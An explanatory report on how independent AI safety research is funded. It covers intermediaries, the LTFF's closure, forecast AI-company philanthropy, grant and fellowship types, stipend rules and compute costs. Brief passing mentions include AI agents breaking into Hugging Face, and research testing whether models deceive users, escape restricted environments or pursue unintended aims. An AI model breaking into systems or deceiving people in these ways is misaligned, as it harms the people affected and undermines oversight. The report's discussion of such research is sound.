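# Funding independent AI safety research: stipends, intermediaries and their effects

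## Who independent AI safety researchers are and who pays them

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Technical researchers test whether a model will deceive its users or break out of a restricted computer environment, try to work out what goes on inside a neural network, or design training methods that make a system's behaviour more predictable. Others study governance, meaning the laws, company rules and international agreements that apply to building such systems. Some of these questions have become practical. After a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, to help analyse the breach, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

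An independent researcher does AI safety research without a salaried post at a university, an AI company or a research organisation such as Redwood Research. The group includes programmers who have left a job to retrain, graduates who have not yet found a post, and experienced people who prefer to choose their own problems. Many are independent only for a time. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was a doctoral student in machine learning when he began doing AI safety research on the side in 2022, with a small grant. He paused the doctorate, took part in a research fellowship in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which he still runs.

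Independent AI safety researchers usually live on a stipend, which is money for living costs over a fixed period, without an employment contract. Funders want to know a stipend's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. If a researcher on a $40,000 stipend would otherwise have done the same work in a doctoral programme, the effect is small, however good the work. Funders tend to be confident that their money makes a difference. Smith asked Alexander Berger, who heads Redwood's largest known backer, whether organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and Berger answered that they "clearly would not". He may well be right about an organisation that needs tens of millions of dollars, but the same confidence is harder to justify for a single researcher, who has more alternatives.

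### From donor to researcher

Rich donors rarely give money directly to researchers. It usually goes through at least one intermediary, an organisation that decides, or helps to decide, which people and projects receive it. The largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which Berger runs and which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

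An early grant shows how money passes from a donor through two organisations to the people it supports. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reproduces the text in which Open Philanthropy (then the Open Philanthropy Project) recommended $150,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI intended to spend the money on stipends, structure and guidance for programmers and other technical people who were considering moving into the field, and it expected each transition to take three to six months. Open Philanthropy's staff assessed MIRI and recommended the grant, and MIRI was to choose the recipients, whom the donor would not meet. MIRI argued that stipends would make it easier for people to leave their jobs, but this is a claim about counterfactual effect made by the organisation that wanted the grant.

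Each link in the funding chain also costs money. In the MIRI scheme, part of the $150,000 had to pay for guidance. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026 and pools several funders' money, charges explicit fees, normally 3% for itself and 2% for the people who evaluate projects. If both fees come out of the gift, 95% of it is passed on.

The main obstacle to a donor with billions funding the programmer directly is staff time. Somebody has to read the application, talk to referees, check for conflicts of interest, settle the legal form, send the money and read the final report. A $25,000 grant therefore takes nearly as much work to assess as a far larger one. Coefficient Giving expects a newly hired AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. At $25,000 a grant, that would mean more than 1,200 grants, or about five every working day. A grantmaker with that target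 therefore looks for organisations that can take a million dollars or more at a time, and leaves the small applications to somebody else.

Coefficient Giving's AI staff have also been shifting effort towards identifying gaps in the field, finding founders and helping them build organisations, which takes far more hours per dollar than answering applications. Another funding process in the field hires outside evaluators for a month or two to allocate millions of dollars, based on fairly simple judgements about which organisations seem good and short of money. This suggests that the capacity to assess established organisations need not be so scarce, but the approach helps less with an unknown applicant who wants six months' living costs and has no track record to check.

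### The small funders, and the collapse of a big one

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) funded those strangers. It belonged to EA Funds, a set of donation funds inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. Donors large and small paid in, and a group of mostly part-time managers chose the grants. Between 2017 and 2026 the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 each. That is enough to support one person for some months, and large foundations seldom make grants so small. Hobbhahn's first grant came from the LTFF.

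For most of 2022 a much richer funder, the FTX Future Fund, also gave grants to individuals and organisations. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had promised.

The effect on grantees depended on how much of their grant had been paid. Those whose grants had been approved but not paid got nothing, even if they had made firm plans around the money. Others had received a first instalment and could not expect a second. Even people who had received the full sum could not safely spend it, because a bankruptcy estate may try to recover payments that a failed company made before its collapse. Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for replacement money, which helped some of them but also made the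 field more dependent on one funder.

A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud, and effective altruism "nearly collapsed", according to The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. The episode showed independent researchers that even an approved grant may go unpaid if the funder runs out of money first. An employer that loses a funder may have reserves or other donors to keep paying its staff for a while, but a person on a stipend usually has neither.

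### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF closed by choice almost four years after FTX collapsed. EA Funds announced the closure and launched a successor on 11 August 2026, according to the dates on the forum page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The fund's head, Caleb Parikh (2026), gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He wrote for himself and noted that the other managers might disagree with parts of it.

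Parikh noted that few other funders made grants in AI safety in 2017. By 2026 several ran high-volume programmes for technical research, policy work and career changes, and more were preparing to spend billions from the staff of AI companies. He thought that spending such sums well depended more on noticing important considerations that others underrate, and acting on them quickly, than on having more hours to evaluate grants. Many others had concluded that the field needed more grantmakers.

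He argued that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that ability. Full-time grantmakers have little contact with technical work or with building an organisation, rarely form a deep view of any area without many years of prior experience, and find it hard to change course because of past commitments to the community. The LTFF had tried to avoid these problems by relying on people who made grants part-time and spent most of their working week on research, policy or running organisations. But Parikh wrote that he and his colleagues now saw other options that felt more impactful than direct grantmaking. He gave the example of Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who had just started Lightcone Commons. He also cited legal friction at CEA.

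Parikh accepts that making small grants takes dedicated staff to get through the volume. So the design that gave the LTFF its judgement also made it hard to run as a dependable service for hundreds of applicants. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, instead has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, a former head of AI grantmaking at another foundation. Parikh did not want to pass on the LTFF name, because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and the new team should earn its own.

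About $3.7 million remained. The managers assigned three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, to existing LTFF applications and other projects aimed at the long-term future, mostly through the first funding round of Lightcone Commons. They kept the final say over how that share was spent because donors had trusted their judgement in particular. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant.

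Because an LTFF manager runs Lightcone Commons, the platform waived its fees on the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the announcement approved of the waiver but thought it missed the larger problem that, in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people who choose them. That is hard to dispute, and the LTFF had the same problem for as long as it existed.

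### How much money there is, and whose it is

The LTFF was far smaller than the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and connecting people). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone, about ten times what the LTFF gave away in its lifetime. A single $36 million grant to Redwood in November 2025 also exceeded the LTFF's lifetime total.

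Little of this funding goes directly to individuals. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team tries to increase the number of able people working on catastrophic risks, mostly those from AI. It gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and had 11 staff in 2026. Its biggest grantees include MATS, which runs a research fellowship, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. A researcher on a MATS stipend may therefore depend on Coefficient Giving without ever having applied to it.

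Funding is more concentrated than the list of organisations suggests. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, from malaria to farm animals (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), and Smith reported that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026. Most of what it has given away so far came from Moskovitz and his wife. Moskovitz is also among the funders in the first round of Lightcone Commons, along with Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of AI safety work, and several anonymous donors. A researcher who applies to three intermediaries may therefore be applying for the same donor's money more than once.

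According to the letter, the new name reflects a growing orientation towards many donors, and the organisation now advises dozens of others. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, paraphrases Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs a charity for wild animals, as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Judging by the figures, AI safety still relies heavily on one, at least for now. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune is far sounder than FTX's was, but a large part of the field would still be affected if they changed their minds.

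### The money that may be coming

New donors could loosen that dependence. The estimate that most people quote comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three sources:

- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, which at a valuation of $850 billion makes about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. She put their combined stake at 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which gives about $90 billion.
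- Anthropic's employees, whose donations of shares the company matches, might add $60 billion.

The total is $370 billion. If the donors spend 10% of it a year, charities receive an extra $37 billion. If valuations double and the donors spend 15%, the figure is closer to $100 billion.

This is a forecast, and Ransohoff calls it "directional napkin math". She says it could fail if the companies stumble as FTX did, their stock market listings are delayed, or the donors prove cautious. The 10% is the least certain number. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave only 1% to 1.5% a year. Applied to the same $370 billion, that rate would yield $4 billion to $6 billion. The contributor also acknowledged that the estimate might be far too low.

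Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so market prices have replaced some of the guesses. The newer figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch, the Associated Press and the company's filing.

| Source of the money | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Canelakes, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about $220 billion | no new figure |
| Anthropic's co-founders | about $90 billion | $112 billion, at $83 a share |
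| Anthropic's employees | about $60 billion | about $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in company match, at $95 a share |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | about $74 billion, at $87.64 a share |

The share prices in the last column differ even though they all date from the same week, and valuations have also varied over longer periods. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, so the pledge tripled on paper in eight months, and it could shrink as quickly. Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until late that year. Donated shares can then stay in donor-advised funds, which are charitable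 accounts with no annual payout requirement.

The money isn't reserved for AI safety either. Anthropic's early gifts have gone to a food bank and other Bay Area charities, to research on the labour market, and to a fellowship that places people in non-profits to help them use AI. Berger told Smith that "we have basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving might become as these donors arrive.

Even so, funders are acting on the forecast. On 30 November 2026 Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, committed a further $3.5 billion to global health charities. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) explained that they were speeding up their giving because they expected large increases in giving from themselves and other funders, linking the words "other funders" to Ransohoff's essay. The Transformative AI Fund's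 founders similarly argue that AI safety organisations need time to grow, so somebody has to fund their early work before the large donors arrive.

Probably little of this money would reach independent researchers. At the LTFF's average grant size, $1 billion would pay for more than 23,000 grants. No intermediary has the staff to assess that many, and probably none has enough good applicants. Large new donors will probably fund organisations, as Coefficient Giving does, and some of those organisations will pay stipends. In the meantime, a researcher who needs money in the winter of 2026–27 has to get it from existing funders.

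## Choosing the form of support

Funders offer money in four main forms. An open-application project grant pays for work the applicant has proposed. A career-transition grant is a stipend for someone studying for, or exploring, a move into the field, and the funder judges it by the career it may lead to. A research fellowship combines a stipend with a mentor, a group of other fellows and usually compute (processor time or paid access to AI models) for a fixed number of months. In a call for research proposals, a funder publishes the problems it wants worked on, sets a deadline and picks the best proposals.

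A funder choosing among these forms is also deciding whether to back a person, a project or a programme, and the choice matters most when plans change. Bryce Cai received a career-transition grant to study technical AI safety on his own. After he was offered an internship in biosecurity, he dropped his original plan and kept the funder's support. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), backs projects at particular institutions, so the grant agreement ends if a grantee moves to another university midway. Donors to MATS fund a programme and leave its staff to choose the fellows and decide what happens when one of them changes direction.

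### Project grants with open applications

Since the LTFF closed, the Transformative AI Fund has been the obvious first place to seek funding for a small project of the applicant's own design. It accepts applications year-round from individuals, new organisations and established ones with a new idea. According to the fund's page, *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Most of the money is for technical AI safety, AI governance, forecasting and work that helps the field grow. A few grants may go to subjects such as the possible sentience of AI systems, while biosecurity and nuclear risk qualify only where they overlap with AI.

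The applicant chooses the topic, which is the main attraction for somebody with an idea that no funder has asked for. EA Funds argues that much early-stage funding is based on funders' views of what ought to exist, and that open applications turn up projects nobody thought to request. It expects such projects to make up a meaningful share of its best grants. The team was new and still raising money when it made this prediction, but the LTFF funded much the same kind of work and, by EA Funds' account, gave many organisations in the field their first funding.

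EA Funds has announced few conditions for its grants. It lists grants in a public database unless it agrees with the grantee that the work needs privacy. It has not announced a standard grant length, so in practice how long the money lasts depends on the budget. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to do very well, which should make it easier for researchers to propose risky projects and later admit that they didn't work.

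The fund's weak point is its size. It started with about $1 million, enough for six grants of $150,000 or about two dozen of the LTFF's average size. The LTFF made around 90 grants a year, and at that pace the money would last about three months without new donations. EA Funds gave no target for response times at the launch and warned that the first months would be slow. It asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports and promised the first before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's donor page, *Effective Altruism Funds*, lists the fund as not yet evaluated. Applicants should check the fund's actual response times before resigning from a job.

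### Career-transition grants

Little of Coefficient Giving's money goes directly to individuals, but its career-transition programme is an exception. According to *Career development and transition funding*, the programme pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates and periods of exploration, for people at any career stage and in any country. Its examples include a software engineer who needs three months to qualify for work in information security and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute. Support for a degree can last longer.

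Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and any university transcripts. They may also have a brief video interview. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks and can sometimes move faster for people who need an earlier answer. In May 2026 it announced that BlueDot Impact, which runs similar grants, would help evaluate applications "for the next several weeks", with Coefficient Giving still making the final decision. When two funders share their reviewing, applying to both probably improves an applicant's chances less than it seems to.

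Applicants don't need published research, but they must explain how the period they want funded would lead to a particular career, and how that career could reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving accepts that the plan may not work out, but wants evidence that the applicant has thought about it critically and in reasonable detail.

The condition most likely to surprise recipients is that they must report any paid work, fellowship or other grant during the grant period, and Coefficient Giving may then change the amount or length of its own grant. Somebody who plans to do freelance programming alongside the study should ask beforehand how the earnings will count. Coefficient Giving may also turn down promising applicants who have found equivalent support elsewhere, because it wants its money to make a difference. Applicants whose other support is heavily restricted can still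 qualify, such as doctoral students whose scholarships fix their research topic or require them to teach.

Cai's grant was meant to support three to six months of transition. It covered his living expenses and a week's visit to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. He had planned to work through introductory projects on topics such as what happens inside neural networks. Instead, he took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, where he built a test of how well AI agents can use computational biology tools to design proteins. The internship led to a full-time job there.

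Cai estimates that without the grant he would still have moved into AI safety, but several months later, and his is a success story that the funder chose to publish. The other three people whom Coefficient Giving profiles also stayed in the field. Profiles chosen in this way show what the money can pay for, but not how often a grant leads to a career in AI safety.

### Research fellowships

A fellowship applicant usually doesn't need a finished project. It is harder to persuade a mentor, who then helps choose and supervise the work. The best-known fellowships are MATS, Constellation's Astra Fellowship and the Anthropic Fellows Program, where Anthropic employees act as mentors. In the cohorts planned up to early 2026, the main phase lasted roughly three months at MATS, three to six at Astra and four at Anthropic. MATS also offered some fellows an extension of six months or more, which gave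 them time to turn a first result into a paper. The organisers revise these terms between cohorts, so only the current call is reliable.

Fellows give up some freedom in return for the structure. They normally work full time between fixed dates, often in Berkeley or London, on a question that suits the mentor's expertise. This works well for a capable programmer or graduate who has few contacts in the field. It suits people less well if they can't move for a few months, or if they already know what they want to study and can't find a mentor interested in it.

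Funding a fellowship also suits a donor who has little staff time and trusts the programme's judgement of people, since one grant can support dozens of newcomers.

### Calls for research proposals

The Alignment Project was one of the largest recent calls of this kind. UK AISI, a government research body, opened it in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* records more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, and the coalition funded 60. That is at most one in thirteen of all applications and nearly six in ten of those shortlisted.

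The £27 million available averages about £450,000 per project, around fourteen times the LTFF's average grant. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of it and wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process.

Applicants first sent an expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited this to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert from UK AISI who had no seat on the final panel. The others received no individual feedback. UK AISI planned to make the last funding decisions ten weeks after the deadline, and announced the awards in February 2026, three months after the planned date for those decisions.

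The conditions were much heavier than those of a career-transition grant. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives the main ones:

- Projects should normally last six to 24 months, or four to six if UK AISI funds them directly.
- Grantees typically have monthly calls with the research sponsor and must submit a final report.
- The funders pay monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. They may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.
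- Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and to license it to others.
- If the grantee cannot complete the project, the funders may stop the money or ask for part of it back.

Payment in arrears is the hardest of these for a small team. A £450,000 project that runs for 18 months costs £25,000 a month, which somebody has to cover until each payment arrives. A university can easily do this, but a researcher living on savings usually can't.

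The call also suited people who already knew how to do the work. UK AISI would not pay for training because it expected teams to have the skills they needed. It said career changers without much research experience were less likely to be approved unless they could show they had delivered work in the field. An engineer with six months free and no publications would therefore have done better to apply to Coefficient Giving with two short statements.

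Funders also decide when calls open and close. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 press release from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, promised a second round that summer. UK AISI later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer more academic grants. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing for the second round would have had to find another funder.

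Something similar happened to the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners and just over $10 million. The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over the fund. It planned to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects aimed at urgent problems, which leaves little room for applicants with broad questions.

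Some calls take applicants less time. In a call that closed on 23 October 2026, the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help to make advanced AI safe. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the foundation estimated that the first application would take under an hour, and it aimed for a final decision within eight weeks. But most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, well beyond what one person needs for a few months.

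### Awards to people without an institution

None of the money in the two big calls went directly to an individual. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared just over $5 million. Four are universities, and the other seven, including Hobbhahn's Apollo Research, are companies, non-profits or research institutes.

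The Alignment Project is harder to count because its rules for independent researchers are not fully consistent. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, and UK AISI told applicants that it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. But the formal guidance required every applicant to name a university, a non-profit or a company. The lead applicant also needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which excluded most doctoral students from leading a project and meant that independent researchers could lead one only by giving up their independence.

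Joining as a collaborator was easier, because collaborators needed no employment contract and could work as consultants, with the host paying them and taking responsibility for them. Some of the 60 grants may well support independent researchers in this way, but UK AISI's announcement gave no figure. The three projects it described belong to a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists two more projects at Stanford, and Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported awards to two of its fellows.

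A large funding call can help an independent researcher join or create an institution, but the other three forms of support are far more realistic for someone who only needs living costs.

### Matching the form to the case

People often need different forms of support at different times. Hobbhahn began with a small grant, then took a fellowship and later founded an organisation that could win funding in a call for proposals. An engineer who wants to change career can also start with a small grant. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course. A career-transition grant from Coefficient Giving then paid for a summer of study and a master's degree in machine learning. She now works at UK AISI, where she investigates whether the most advanced AI models show signs of pursuing aims their developers did not intend. A fellowship would suit an engineer who already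 has the technical skills and mainly needs research experience. Anyone who applies for both a grant and a fellowship should tell each funder about the other application.

The best form of support for a researcher with an unusual agenda depends on their reputation. The Alignment Project funded some unusual ideas, including work by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. But both are established professors, and the scheme required every proposal to show that the team could deliver and that the work was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice. A researcher with an equally unusual idea but no such record has a better chance with an open application for a small grant, which can pay for a first result to show larger funders.

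Founders have fewer sources of support. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and training grants for individuals but much less to help new organisations start. It says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. EA Funds is raising money for such grants, so it has an interest in making this case, but the terms of the other schemes support it. The career-transition programme funds individual careers, fellowships take people one at a time, and large calls require a registered body with staff.

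If the new organisation will train people or run events, its founders can also try Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. This programme takes applications from individuals and organisations at any time, but it is not primarily for direct research. Most founders can ignore the funder's call for incubators, due on 18 December 2026 (*Apply for Funding*), because it is for people who want to help others start organisations.

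Founders should also consider later funding before they register an organisation. In the Alignment Project, non-profits received grants, while a company might be offered investment in return for part ownership. A body that sold goods or services could also be ineligible under British subsidy rules if it had already received more than £315,000 in such support over three financial years.

| Case | Apply first for | Consider next | Usually a poor fit |
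|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer changing career | A career-transition grant for three to six months of study | A fellowship, if the engineer can already run experiments and can relocate | A call for proposals, which expects a research record and may not pay for training |
| A researcher with an unusual agenda | A small project grant from a fund that takes open applications | A call for proposals, through a host institution, once there is a result to show. A doctoral student tied to another topic can try for a career-transition grant | A fellowship, unless a mentor wants to supervise that agenda |
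| A team of two about to found an organisation | A project grant of $25,000 to $150,000 for a pilot | Coefficient Giving's capacity-building programme, if the organisation will train or connect people. A call for proposals, once it has a legal form and some cash in reserve | Career-transition grants and fellowships, which support the founders as individuals |

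## Setting the stipend, compute budget and relocation money

Once a funder has chosen a form of support, it makes sense to set the stipend, compute budget and relocation money separately. The stipend depends mainly on the person, the compute budget on the planned experiments, and the relocation money on where the funder would like the person to work.

### Three rules for the stipend

The cheapest rule is to cover the cost of living. The applicant lists rent, food and other expenses, and the funder pays the total if it looks reasonable. Coefficient Giving's career-transition programme allows this, since applicants in any country propose their own budgets. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on 327 LTFF grants, lists one of $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research by somebody who was also starting a local group in Buenos Aires. That $1,000 a month would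 not pay for a room in many American cities.

This rule works for parents if the funder counts the cost of raising children. But the funder then has to ask about rent, childcare and perhaps a partner's income, and people who live expensively get more. Senior engineers with a mortgage will often find the offer too low to consider.

The LTFF usually followed a different rule, especially for new grantees without a record. Its managers offered about 70% of what they thought the person would earn in a similar industry job in the same place. For an engineer who could earn $200,000, that comes to $140,000 a year, or $70,000 for six months. Managers then compared this target with the applicant's request. They would normally approve a six-month request for $68,000 unchanged and would probably reduce one for $100,000. They were less likely to raise a request that looked too low, so applicants who knew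 the going rate did better.

Caleb Parikh defended the size of these stipends in an appendix to the report. He wrote that many grantees could take jobs in technology or finance, and that some could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. A stipend also comes without health insurance or an office, and often with less security than a job. These are good reasons to pay more than bare living costs, but the 70 per cent rule becomes hard to afford for grantees who could earn the most elsewhere. Seventy per cent of $400,000 is $280,000, more than seven times the average of the 327 grants in the report.

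Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, described the 70% figure as a middle ground. He thought much lower stipends would lose able people to industry, and much higher ones would attract people who hoped to be left alone with the money. He also thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Together, the two adjustments give a stipend of 84% to 98% of the industry salary. Habryka cited both principles when he explained a $220,000 stipend for a year's work by Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher. After FTX collapsed, he was no longer sure, and wondered whether the field should set stipends it could keep paying in a bad year, even if that meant losing some talent.

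This rule disadvantages people who have never earned much, such as philosophers and people in low-wage countries, who may get a fraction of what a former software engineer gets for the same work. In the forum comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay, since most individual grantees seemed to be doing academic research. Another reader replied that much of professors' compensation is prestige and tenure, which the LTFF could not offer. That is convincing for professors, but a recent graduate's academic alternative is usually a doctoral stipend, which doesn't come with tenure either.

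Most fellowships pay a flat rate, which is easy to advertise and avoids negotiation. MATS pays $1,600 a week and also provides housing. The stipend is good money for a student, but about 42% of the old salary for an engineer who earned $200,000. A parent of two gets the same as a single person. Researchers in countries with low living costs would do very well on a flat rate if they could stay at home, but most of these programmes want them in Berkeley, London or Cambridge.

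For a small funder, a published flat rate with supplements for dependants and housing is probably the best compromise. It costs far less than the 70% rule, and the funder has to ask personal questions only of people who want a supplement. Senior researchers may still need a negotiated amount, and a funder who wants to support one should budget for it from the start.

### What programmes pay now, and what the LTFF paid

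The table shows recent rates from six fellowships, with weekly figures calculated where a programme gives only a total. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page describe two programmes mentioned earlier, and Anthropic publishes the rate for its fellows. The other three are British. LASR Labs has teams of three or four write a paper in London, Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship there, and ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge, with terms set out in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

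| Programme | Stipend | Per week | What else fellows get |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Berkeley and London, winter 2027 | $19,200 for 12 weeks | $1,600 | Housing, travel, office, lunch and dinner on weekdays |
| Anthropic, Berkeley or London, cohorts from May and July 2026 | Paid weekly | $3,850 in the US, £2,310 in the UK | Shared workspace, benefits that vary by country |
| Astra, run by Constellation, Berkeley | $8,400 a month for five months | About $1,940 | Workspace, shared daily meals |
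| LASR Labs, London, winter 2027 | £15,000 for 13 weeks | About £1,150 | Food, office, flights |
| ERA, Cambridge, winter 2027 | £10,000 for 10 weeks, including rent | £1,000 | Travel, office, meals during working hours |
| Pivotal, London, summer 2026 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, for nine weeks | About £670 or £890 | £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London, travel, office, weekday meals |

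Anthropic pays by far the most. Its American rate works out at about $200,000 a year, so the engineer in the earlier example would lose hardly any income. Its British rate of £2,310 a week is about $3,070 at $1.33 to the pound, a fifth less than fellows get in Berkeley.

Housing makes the other rates harder to compare. Astra pays about $340 a week more than MATS, or nearly $1,500 a month, but its list of benefits doesn't include housing. A fellow who would have to pay more than that for a room in Berkeley is better off at MATS. According to Opportunity Desk (2025), a website that lists such openings, ERA offered its early 2026 cohort free accommodation and eight weeks' pay at a rate of £34,125 a year, or about £656 a week. Fellows now get £1,000 a week and find their own room, so they are worse off than the earlier cohort if their rent is more than £344 a week, or roughly £1,490 a month.

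Rates have also risen quickly. MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026, and its winter stipend is 28% higher. LASR offered £11,000 for the cohort that began in July 2026 (Nawab, 2026, *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*) and raised this by 36% for the cohort starting six months later. The programmes probably compete for some of the same applicants, so a funder who copies last year's figure may lose its first choices to other programmes.

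Amounts vary more when a funder judges each case separately, as the LTFF's grants from 2022 and early 2023 show. Those grants are dated but still a useful check on a budget. Six-month research stipends for one person included $6,000, $11,000, $15,000, $30,000, $50,000 and $70,000. Some of that spread reflects where people lived and what they had earned before. The LTFF also paid smaller sums for narrower needs, such as $12,000 for two months' living expenses while somebody waited to start at an American think tank, and $1,200 for 40 hours' work to finish a paper. It split the cost of a two-year stipend for Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, with MIRI, each paying half. The LTFF's half was $100,000.

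### What a compute budget buys

Researchers spend compute money in two main ways. They rent processors by the hour, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), to run models that anyone can download, or they pay a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI for access to its models. The company charges by the token, a piece of text that averages somewhat less than a word.

Some companies give researchers credits instead of cash. The credits are as good as money to someone who already planned to use that company's models. They are less useful to someone who needs a different provider, and they may expire, so a funder should count them at less than face value.

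A fellow's compute budget can now be larger than the stipend. MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for technical research and up to $8,000 for other work, on top of a $6,400 stipend. Constellation offers up to $15,000 a month for experimental work, on top of an $8,400 stipend. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for compute, a little less than it pays its fellows in the US. MATS raised its compute budget from $12,000 for the whole summer 2026 programme, or about $4,000 a month, to $8,000 a month in the autumn and up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows in winter.

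Two examples show what such sums can buy. They assume that a GPU costs $3 an hour and that a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Actual prices differ between providers and change every few months.

The first example is a small interpretability experiment, which studies what happens inside a model. The researcher wants to know whether a simple classifier can detect a model's false answers from its internal activity. The experiment uses three small open models, each of which fits on one GPU.

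- Writing and debugging the code takes 80 GPU-hours.
- Each model answers four kinds of question, at five hours for each kind, which makes 60 hours.
- The researcher repeats those runs twice to check that the result holds, which adds 120 hours.
- The total is 260 hours, or $780. Allowing half as much again for failed runs brings it to $1,170, and $100 of data storage makes $1,270.

The second example is an evaluation study, which measures how models behave. The researcher gives each of five commercial models 300 tasks and runs every task five times, for a total of 7,500 runs. The models act as agents that take many steps and reread the whole history at each step, so each run uses about 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens.

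- Reading costs $1.00 a run and writing costs $0.25, so 7,500 runs cost $9,375.
- Another model grades each run. It reads 12,000 tokens and writes 500, which costs about seven cents a run, or $544 in all.
- A pilot at a tenth of the size adds $992. The total is about $10,900.

About three-quarters of that expense comes from the agents' repeated reading. If the same five models only answered short questions, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 500 each time, the 7,500 runs would cost about $130. Funders should therefore ask how many steps each run takes before they ask how many models the applicant wants to test. Providers may charge less for text that a model has already read, which could considerably reduce the cost of the agent runs.

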